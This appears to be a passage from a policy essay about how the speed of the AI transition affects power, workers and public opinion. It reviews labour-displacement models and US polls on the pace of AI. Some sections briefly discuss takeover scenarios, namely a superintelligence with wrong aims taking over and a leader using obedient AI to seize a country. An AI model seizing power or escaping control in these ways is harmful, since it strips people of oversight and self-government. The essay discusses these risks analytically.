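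In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would stay so passive. He complains that in gradual scenarios every reaction makes the decline worse. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's ruling party controls technology more tightly. A worldwide and permanent loss of influence therefore seems less likely to him.

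Jedlička thinks the largest disruption might come before superintelligence. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, people who expected AI to take away their livelihoods and power might revolt while AI was still fairly weak. He calls this kind of disruption a social singularity.

He is right that people would react, but his historical examples do not show that they would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and he grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Strikers have power because their employers need them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. So resistance has the best chance while the economy still depends on people, and a slow takeoff makes that period longer. That period might not be peaceful, since Jedlička expects serious conflict between people who depend on AI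 and people who have lost out to it.

### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence think that most of these problems can wait for it. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong aims will take over, so the other problems will no longer matter, while one with the right aims can solve them better than anyone could today. On this view, alignment is the only problem to work on beforehand, and a fast takeoff is attractive because help arrives sooner.

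MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much more quickly, or planning for nanotechnology that will probably arrive late in the process. But some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them. If a general or a company director used human-level AI to seize a country, that person would also control the superintelligence that came later, and nobody else could use it to restore democracy.

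Other problems can be solved only early on. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and an old one can be hard to replace. The main treaty on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any changes. Voters and company boards also need time to replace leaders, so the people in charge when a fast takeoff began would probably still be in charge when it ended.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each had a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence first and dominating the world. Both should prefer a guaranteed 40% of the benefits to a 50% chance of getting them all, because even 40% would be enormous. Once one country had won, it would no longer have this reason to share.

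The case for waiting also relies on an ambiguity in the word "aligned". An AI that faithfully obeys its owner is aligned in one sense, but it would help a tyrant as readily as anyone else. An AI that refused to help anyone seize power would be much more useful to everybody else, but its developers would have to build it that way before someone who wanted power gained control of it. Leaders would also have to listen to it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty even though governments can already get impartial expert advice.

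A fast takeoff would shorten the wait for help, so fewer problems would arise in the meantime, but it would also leave less time to make the agreements that have to come first. The hardest part of an agreement between the United States and China would be stopping the winner from breaking it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult. Each country might trust the other's AI more if its own inspectors could check that the AI would refuse orders to break the agreement. Nobody can yet check that reliably, and in a six-month takeoff researchers would have very little time to learn how.

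## Does a shorter transition do less harm to workers?

Most people live on wages, so the speed of the transition would affect them mainly through their jobs. A slow transition might shrink one occupation after another for decades. A fast one might put tens of millions of people out of work within a few years, but it could also make goods cheap and governments rich much sooner. Some people therefore hope that a fast transition would shorten the hardship.

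How quickly employers adopt AI matters more to workers than the speed of takeoff, and the two can differ greatly. AI could go from human level to superintelligence in six months while employers take twenty years to put it to full use.

### The hope of quick abundance

Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI, runs a company called Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. It trains AI agents to do office work, and its founders want to automate all jobs. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* points out that in mid-2025 the company had no detailed plan for the people who would lose their jobs. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gave an outline a few months later. The founders expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps to less than a person needs to survive, but they think most people would still be far better off, living on investments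 and government payments.

Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They argue that with trillions of digital workers, everyone could live like a Qatari citizen. If American output grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They want to reach this future "as soon as possible".

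Altman makes a milder version of the same argument in *The Gentle Singularity*. He writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will get richer so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. Fortune (2026) reports that by March 2026 he was also predicting "a painful adjustment" over the next few years. In *AI: How Do We Avoid Societal Collapse and Build a Utopia?*, Tomas Pueyo expects social conflict on the way to abundance but still wants as much automation as possible, as fast as possible, because it lowers the cost of everything.

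There is a reasonable argument that a short transition would be kinder to workers, although none of these writers says that losing a job suddenly hurts less than losing it gradually. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers do worst when a machine is only slightly better than they are, because it takes their jobs but barely lowers prices. A vastly better machine makes its products almost free, and people spend the money they save on things that still need human work. A quick transition would shorten the period in which AI replaces workers without making goods much cheaper. Sudden mass unemployment would also be hard for politicians to ignore. In 2020 the American government sent money to most households within weeks, which it has never done for a slowly declining trade.

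One problem with this argument is that jobs could disappear before the wealth arrives. Even if the economy grew by 30% a year, it would take almost nine years to grow tenfold. After two years it would be only 1.7 times as large, and governments would be losing the taxes they now collect on wages. Governments could not rely on the profits of today's technology companies either. Pueyo cites an estimate that seven of the largest would have $450 billion of spare cash in 2025, or about $110 a month for each American. If the future were rich enough, governments could in principle pay for the transition by borrowing against later growth, but they would have to choose to do so.

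Barnett and colleagues expect governments to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. They note that rich countries have raised social spending from less than 10% of output to between 15% and 35% over the past century, and that wealthy people have failed to stop them. But Aksel Sterri, in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, thinks working people won welfare states by organising and striking. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects AI to take that power away, which would leave workers unable to win a basic income. They could still vote, but Sterri doubts that unemployed people would agree on what to demand, and he fears that democracy might not last.

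The historical trend doesn't resolve this question, because governments built up social spending over a hundred years, while employers still needed nearly everyone. If Sterri is even partly right, workers need to secure generous support before they lose their jobs, and a short transition gives them less time to do it.

### How a queue can cause permanent losses

People who lose their jobs while other jobs remain can retrain, but only as fast as colleges and employers can take them. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, the economist Levy Yeyati (2026) argues that because of this limit, faster automation does more harm even when the total amount of automation stays the same.

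Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people lose their jobs to AI and a country can retrain one million a year. If the losses come evenly over ten years, nobody waits for retraining. If they all come within two years, four million people are waiting at the end of the first year and eight million at the end of the second. The last worker starts a new job in year ten in both cases, so the disruption ends no sooner in the faster transition, and the average worker waits about four years longer.

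Now suppose that at the end of each year a tenth of the people still waiting give up and never work again. The table shows the two-year case, in millions of people.

| Year | Lose their jobs | Retrain | Give up | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
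| 7 | 0 | 1.0 | under 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The queue clears two years early, but only because about 2.6 million people have left it for good, whereas nobody does in the ten-year case. Doubling the number of places would cut the number who leave to about 1.3 million. Spreading the job losses over twenty years instead of ten would make no difference to how many leave, because the country can already keep up at ten years.

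Levy Yeyati's model is more complicated, because it lets the queue affect how people behave. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If *a* is the share of the automatable jobs that AI has already taken, it grows at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*),

where *κ* is the speed of adoption. If AI eventually takes a share *s* of all jobs, the losses peak at *sκ*/4 a year, when half of those jobs have gone. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the losses in the worst period without changing the total.

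Each year a fraction *ρ* of the people waiting find new work and a fraction *μ* give up for good. Levy Yeyati sets *ρ* at 0.2 in his main example. He lets *μ* rise when people lose jobs faster than the system retrains them, and when wages fall in the jobs they are training for because more retrained people are competing for those jobs.

He then compares two economies in which AI takes 35% of jobs. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% complete in a little over four years in the fast economy and in 29 years in the slow one. At the end, 14.7% of the working-age population has permanently left the labour force in the fast economy, compared with 6.8% in the slow one. This means more than two in five people who lost their jobs never work again after fast adoption, compared with about one in five after slow adoption.

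This gap depends on people giving up more readily when the queue is crowded. If *μ* were constant, the share of displaced workers who dropped out would be *μ*/(*ρ* + *μ*) whatever the speed, *κ*. The model doesn't limit the number of retraining places, so a longer queue also means more people retraining each year. As some evidence that workers react as he assumes, Levy Yeyati cites research on American towns that competed with Chinese imports, where jobs and pay stayed low for more than a decade and many people stopped looking for work. But nobody has yet tested the model on AI, and he leaves that for later.

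Employers have little reason to slow down on their own, because a company that replaces its staff keeps the savings while the extra crowding harms everyone else in the queue. In Levy Yeyati's example, adoption would rise from 10% to 90% in about twelve years at the best speed, and in about five at his illustrative market speed. These durations are tentative because they depend on his choice to count a year of permanent exit from the workforce as five times as bad as a year of unemployment. His more useful finding is that better retraining raises the best speed, so a country that builds up its training system first can safely automate faster.

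Average wages could make a fast transition look better for workers than it is. After about 33 years, people who still have jobs earn more in the fast economy than in the slow one, because fewer people are left to compete with them.

The main version of the model leaves out most of what the hopeful writers are counting on. It doesn't include new kinds of job or the extra demand for workers that comes from higher output. Levy Yeyati says that leaving out the extra demand overstates the case for slowing down, and in an extension he finds that fast creation of new jobs makes fast adoption less harmful. But he also leaves out retirement and young people entering work, although his comparison runs for a century. Over 29 years, many people in shrinking occupations would retire, and their children would train for something else. Including these changes would probably make the slow path look better.

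Beraja and Zorzi (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Inefficient Automation*, using a different model in which no one gives up. They assume that people who lose their jobs move to new ones slowly and cannot borrow enough to live on meanwhile. In the model, firms automate too much because they ignore how poor this makes people early in the transition. According to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022), which describes an early version based on American automation since the 1970s, halving the pace of automation would help workers about as much as permanently raising their consumption by 4%. This reason for slowing down depends on governments being unable to give these workers enough money, so it would be much weaker with the generous support that Barnett and colleagues predict.

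Both models also assume that workers have other work to move to. If AI could do almost everything, retraining would not lead to a new job. Korinek and Juelfs find in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022) that society should then phase out work as income from machines rises, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Many people do not want a world without work, but in that world an income that did not depend on a job would help them more than a short queue for retraining.

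### Why faster growth can be a reason to wait

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) show that a technology that promises more growth can deserve slower adoption if it might also do great damage. They count mass unemployment as one possible kind of damage, along with disinformation and cyberattacks.

In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has switched may be unable to go back. For example, a company that has dismissed its experienced staff cannot easily rebuild the old way of working. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to start with the safest sectors and add others as confidence grows.

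Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why higher growth can call for more patience. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so an irreversible mistake gets worse faster. High growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4% a year in their example. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the present value of each year's output falls by 4 − 2.6 = 1.4% a year, and missing the first year loses about 1.4% of the total benefit. If it grows by 3.8%, missing that year loses only 0.2%, but the total damage from a permanent harm rises from about 71 times the first year's damage to 500 times. With a 20% chance of disaster, they find that full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

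The result reverses if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, and faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner. The model also cannot be applied to the growth that people expect from a fast takeoff, because its sums become infinite once growth reaches the discount rate of 4%. And its typical household lives forever, so it loses little from a ten-year delay. The delay would matter more to a 60-year-old waiting for a cure, as Bostrom's model of delay shows.

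Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Barnett thinks people learn mostly through use, which would favour trying AI widely while it is still weak. Acemoglu and Lensman's model shows that enormous benefits are an incomplete argument for hurrying, since they would be just as large if they came a little later, but it does not establish that AI adoption should take half a century.

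### Will there be new jobs, and is adoption slow anyway?

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), people who are alarmed about jobs assume that AI will soon be able to do most white-collar tasks, that employers will quickly use it to replace people, and that too few new jobs will appear. Critics usually dispute the last two assumptions.

There is good historical evidence that demand for workers can recover. Farming once employed 80% to 90% of Americans and now employs less than 2%, yet according to AI Frontiers, real income per worker is about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century. Machines made food cheap, and people shifted their spending to work that machines did badly. Andreessen's firm a16z similarly argues in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that people made rich by AI will spend their money on new services.

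As long as AI still has important weaknesses, the move out of farming is a strong argument against the fear that work will vanish for good. It is a weaker answer to worries about speed, because it took about two centuries. English farm workers smashed threshing machines after the machines spread quickly and took away their winter work. AI Frontiers notes that areas with plenty of other jobs had few or no riots, which fits Levy Yeyati's view that the harm depends on how easily people can move to other work as well as on speed.

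The other common reply is that employers adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The evidence up to March 2026 was mixed. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that stories of people losing their jobs to AI were becoming common, but unemployment had not spiked. In a survey it cites, 75% of several hundred industry experts expected white-collar employment to grow more slowly or shrink by 2030.

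At least one large job cut came suddenly. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that his company Block would go from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people, according to AI Frontiers. One company is too little evidence to judge how quickly the rest of the economy is changing, and companies may have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

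Transformer judged that the data fitted either an ordinary technological change or the early stages of something larger. The data are evidence against the claim that AI had caused mass unemployment by then. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it could stay low even if many workers gave up, as they do in Levy Yeyati's model.

Even if companies have been slow to adopt AI so far, that is poor evidence about adoption during a fast takeoff. Researchers at MIT asked expert workers to judge AI's output on text-based tasks. According to MIT Sloan, the output was at least barely good enough to use unedited on roughly half to three-quarters of the tasks. If employers are using only a small part of what AI can do, as Amodei believes, they could start using the rest quite suddenly. A recession might push them to. Levy Yeyati cites research showing that routine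 jobs tend to disappear in recessions and not come back. More capable AI might also do much of the reorganising that now slows adoption.

If an occupation shrinks by about 3% a year, employers can manage mostly by not replacing people who retire. An article quoted in Hot Air's *Is AI Going to Wipe Out Millions of Jobs?* (2026) gives lift operators as an example and reports the economist David Autor's view that faster declines become "problematic". If an occupation shrank by 10% or 20% a year, retirements would not be enough, and employers would have to dismiss many experienced workers at once.

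## What people think about the speed of AI and the future it promises

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. It found that 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

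About eight in ten adults in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. So Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown ranks fairly low among the public's priorities. But people can call something important without giving anything up for it, so these figures don't show how much progress they would sacrifice for human control.

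Quinnipiac University's pollsters came closer to that in a survey of September 24–27, because their question included a drawback. They asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI development, and 86% said yes while 9% said no, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question didn't mention what people might have to wait for if development slowed.

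### How much depends on the question

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls with their exact wording. The table adds a sixth, from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The last three columns are percentages.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Too fast, or should slow or stop | Right pace, or should keep it | Too slow, or should speed up |
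|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, Jan 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The "use" of AI | 59 | 33 | 6 |
| Pew, Feb 17–23 | US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63 | 19 | 2 |
| CBS News/YouGov, Sept 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do about speed | 55 | 37 | 7 |
| Quinnipiac, Sept 24–27 | 1,202 adults | What companies should do about "powerful AI systems" | 77 | 14 | 5 |
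| AP-NORC, Sept 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology is "developing too fast" | 64 | 27 | 8 |
| Economist/YouGov, Oct 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71 | 21 | 1 |

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a seventh poll, in which half of the voters said AI was moving too fast. That is a smaller share than in any of the other six.

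In very similar polls about a week apart, CBS found that 55% of respondents wanted to stop or slow down AI development, while Quinnipiac found 77%. Sampling error is far too small to explain a gap of 22 points, and opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in a week. The wording probably explains most of it. CBS asked what American companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" and offered four options: stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up. Quinnipiac also offered four options, but added "until their safety can be evaluated" to stopping and slowing down, so someone who chose the current pace could easily feel they were voting against safety checks. The share who wanted to stop was 12% in the CBS poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's respondents were choosing to stop until safety could be evaluated, so the 30% shouldn't be read as support for ending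 AI development.

 The safety condition makes 77% a better measure of support for checking AI first than of support for slowing it down.

The Axios Harris poll of May 2025 had a more lopsided result. Of 2,123 adults asked about companies' approach to AI, 77% wanted them to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). The other 23% chose the alternative, which The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes as moving fast and risking mistakes. Few people want a company to get things wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how fast they want AI to go.

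Poll results also depend on whether people can answer "not sure". In Pew's February survey, 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", a higher share than in any other poll of this kind in the first half of the year. In a poll of May 9–11, YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 2% "too slow", which leaves no room for people who were unsure. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, "too fast" fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike, but "about right" also fell, to 22%. More people had not picked a side, and opinion had probably not shifted in either direction.

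Many people have only a vague idea of AI. In March 2026, 34% of adults told Quinnipiac they knew "just some" about it, and 19% said "hardly anything" (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). These people can still pick "too fast" from a list of answers, but they might pick something else if the list changed.

It is unclear whether people would worry less if they knew more about AI. In March, 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, but the figure was 62% among people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves (YouGov, 2026), which may reflect fear of the unfamiliar. But people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about extinction. In late 2024, 49% of them were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports. People who are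 already worried may read more about AI, however, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge. Chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024, and about a quarter of adults now use one daily, yet Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes Americans as deeply sceptical of AI.

### What people may mean by "too fast"

None of the questions in the table mentions the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, so people can answer "too fast" without believing in a fast takeoff or having heard of one. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He could lose his job to AI that never comes close to superintelligence. A 62-year-old woman in Albuquerque expected AI to keep progressing fast, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". She worried instead that people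 would overuse it, become lazy and lose touch with each other.

Fox News asked about the "use" of AI, which concerns adoption. A respondent could think that schools and employers are adopting AI too quickly but have no opinion about how quickly laboratories are improving it. The answers may also partly reflect feelings unrelated to AI. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 57% of Americans feel unable to keep pace with the world in general.

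In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% said in March 2026 that AI was developing faster than they had expected. This is the closest thing to a forecast, but it concerns past progress, and people who had expected very little could have said the same about modest progress.

The polls also don't separate the date when powerful AI arrives from the speed of what follows. Someone who agreed with Bostrom that human-level AI should come early, and that developers should then pause, would have no good answer to AP-NORC's question, because the present pace would be too slow and the later one might be much too fast. Pollsters would have to ask separately when AI should reach human level and how long the next stage should take.

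### Fear of extinction

In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 17% were almost certain of it and 22% saw little or no risk. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance, a smaller partisan gap than there is on the speed of AI. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

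Only 48% of people in the same poll supported an outright pause, so more than a quarter of those who saw at least a moderate chance of destruction did not support one. Among Trump voters, 44% supported a pause and 40% wanted companies to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

Concern was even higher in Quinnipiac's September survey, in which 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. But a person who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. "Moderate" is no more precise, since it might mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. Neither result measures how likely the public thinks a catastrophe is, let alone what probability it would accept.

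People also tend to express concern about extinction whatever the cause. In an older YouGov poll that listed nine possible causes, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, and about one in ten were concerned about all nine. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41% were concerned (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). Some of the fear of AI in these polls is probably a general unease that people would also express about other threats.

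The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that two-thirds of adults see at least a 61% chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity". But the question assumed that companies would develop it without proper safeguards, and people who expect safeguards could still give that answer. Significant harm is also much less severe than extinction.

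In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. The first group's fears are closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's warnings about dictators with obedient AI than to Yudkowsky's warnings about AI that nobody controls.

### Whether opinion is changing

Few pollsters have asked comparable questions about AI for long, according to Our World in Data, so it is hard to tell how opinion has changed. The safest method is to follow one question from one pollster over time.

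In Pew surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). In Quinnipiac polls, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September.

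Gallup (2026) reports that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The sharp rise after 2025 only returned the share to about its 2023 level, so a trend drawn from two polls can mislead. Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% do.

YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race increased after March 2025. In September 2026, many Americans still expected big benefits from AI, but concern was rising quickly (YouGov, 2026).

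The record on speed is much shorter. YouGov found that 71% of people thought AI was moving too fast in May 2026, and 71% again in October. The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown all came between the two polls. Excluding the 7% who said they didn't know in October raises that month's figure to 76%, so opinion may have shifted a little, although the October poll sampled registered voters and the May one sampled all adults. Most of the people who say AI is moving too fast seem to have thought so before the events of the summer.

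The gap between the parties widened. In May, YouGov found Democrats nine points more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", and three weeks later the gap was five points. By October it was 23 points, with 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans giving that answer. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September, and CBS found one of 27. Part of YouGov's increase may come from the change of sample, but the timing suggests that party politics also contributed. Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September, and Hendrix cites a report that Democrats then attacked his resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign. Voters often take cues from their own party on subjects they know little about. If that happened here, opinion could shift again when politicians change their positions.

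Polls conflict on how concern varies with age. In January, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI use was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. YouGov's May poll also found older people more worried about speed, with 79% of those 65 and over saying "too fast" (Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026)). But in September, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. Young adults may have changed their minds, though one reversal between different pollsters is weak evidence of that. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that they are growing more wary, with fear for jobs as a main concern, and nearly half of those under 30 told Gallup that AI does more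 harm than good (Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*).

### The hopeful future, as the public sees it

Most of these polls ask about what could go wrong. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI developers describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

| View | Share of adults |
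|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| See an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and 15% were unsure. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". She writes that people who work on AI safety tend to assume that a world that avoids extinction is a good one. If Hubinger's estimate is correct, developers are asking the public to accept a 10% risk of death in return for a future that most people don't want. Teslo thinks people sense that they would lose the influence they now have through their work, a loss that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. She sees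 a case for a pause if developers can't avoid such a future at the present speed.

This result is a problem for Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who promise almost exactly the world that 65% oppose. It matters less for Amodei, whose hopeful essay is mostly about curing disease. Teslo limits her conclusion to the "socio-economic dimension", and she mentions no cures, longer lives or guaranteed incomes when she reports the results. Unless the questions offered such benefits, the survey measured only what people think of a world without work. Someone could dislike that world and still accept it in exchange for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, just as people accept unpleasant surgery for the sake of their health.

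An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that most still wanted the dignity and purpose of a job, even if they didn't need one for a sustainable income. Fewer than 30% of young adults, one of the keenest groups, thought it would be good to be free to pursue their interests. People also preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income. So a basic income alone would probably not win most of them over to the future in *Life after work*. Shared ownership might help, since the most popular view was that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI.

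The promise of cures might change more minds. Americans are optimistic about AI's scientific advances but fear for jobs, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the 2025 survey behind Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), more people expected AI to make things better than worse. These results are compatible with Blue Rose's, since a person can want AI to produce new medicines without wanting to stop working.

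Blue Rose's finding that 58% would press the button also needs careful interpretation. In the CBS poll in September, only 12% chose to stop development, but another 43% chose to slow it down, for a total of 55%, close to Blue Rose's figure. If the only alternative to the button was to let AI carry on as before, many people who would rather slow it down may have said they would press it. The button also works everywhere at once and takes no effort, whereas a real halt would need inspections and an agreement with China.

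Teslo compares the 20% who welcome a world without work with the 23% who wanted the United States to take over Greenland. But opinions about a world without work are likely to change more easily, because many respondents had probably never thought about it until Blue Rose asked them, while politicians had already argued about Greenland in public.

Blue Rose has also used slanted questions before. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* quotes a March 2026 question that asked people to choose between help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose help for workers. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that favours rapid innovation, objects that the firm also tested a political advert claiming that AI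 would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. No mainstream research supports that number. The November survey was separate, and its result on human decisions agrees with AP-NORC's on human control. But the March questions are a good reason not to rely heavily on any single percentage from Blue Rose.

### Experts and other countries

People who work on AI expect far more good from it than the public does. In a comparison that Pew published in April 2025, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, against 23% of the public. Similarly, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, against 24% of the public. Experts may understand the technology better, but they are also the people most likely to get rich from it. While 74% of them thought AI very likely to make people more productive, only 22% thought it very likely to make people happier.

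The gap is much smaller on speed. More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". Like Amodei, they had high hopes for AI but also wanted some way to slow down.

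Researchers also worry about harms other than loss of control. In a 2025 survey, their top concerns were misinformation (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%) (Tech Brew, 2025). In the same survey, 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AI that matches or beats people at most tasks, and 24% disagreed. The question gave no date, so it measures neither timelines nor takeoff speed.

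Concern about AI is relatively high in the United States. In June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. Faverio and Kikuchi report that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Lower concern doesn't have to mean more excitement, because people could also say they felt both equally. And since the question was about daily life, people could be relaxed about chatbots and still want companies to approach superintelligence slowly.

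*What does the public think about AI* mainly reviews surveys from North America and Europe, and it warns against applying the findings elsewhere. The consent that Häggström asks for would have to come from the whole world, and Americans make up only about 4% of its population.

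## How framing changes opinion

Many people seem to have no settled opinion about the speed of AI, so when a pollster asks, they base their answer on whatever comes to mind. Framing changes what comes to mind, as when Quinnipiac mentioned safety checks.

A message makes one consideration prominent, such as cures for disease or the loss of human control, and the reader judges whether it is relevant and believable. If it is, it counts for more in the reader's opinion. The reader doesn't need to form new beliefs, because most people already hold several ideas about AI that support different opinions. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) calls these ideas mindsets, and argues that what matters is how strong each one is and how people apply it to the issue.

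A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose someone scores a fast takeoff at +4 for its effects on medicine and −5 for its effects on human control. If *w* is the weight on medicine and the rest of the weight goes to control, the person's overall opinion is

4*w* − 5(1 − *w*).

With equal weights, the person's opinion is −0.5, which is mildly against. An article can change that opinion by changing the weights, even if the person's beliefs about medicine and control stay the same. An article about cures might raise *w*, the weight on medicine, to 0.7, which moves the opinion to +1.3, while one about runaway AI might lower *w* to 0.3, which moves it to −2.3.

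Framing often has much less effect than this. Someone who reads both articles may end up with nearly equal weights again. Someone who has argued about AI for years already has both considerations in mind, so one more article changes little. Someone who distrusts the writer may not believe the article and so may keep the same weights as before.

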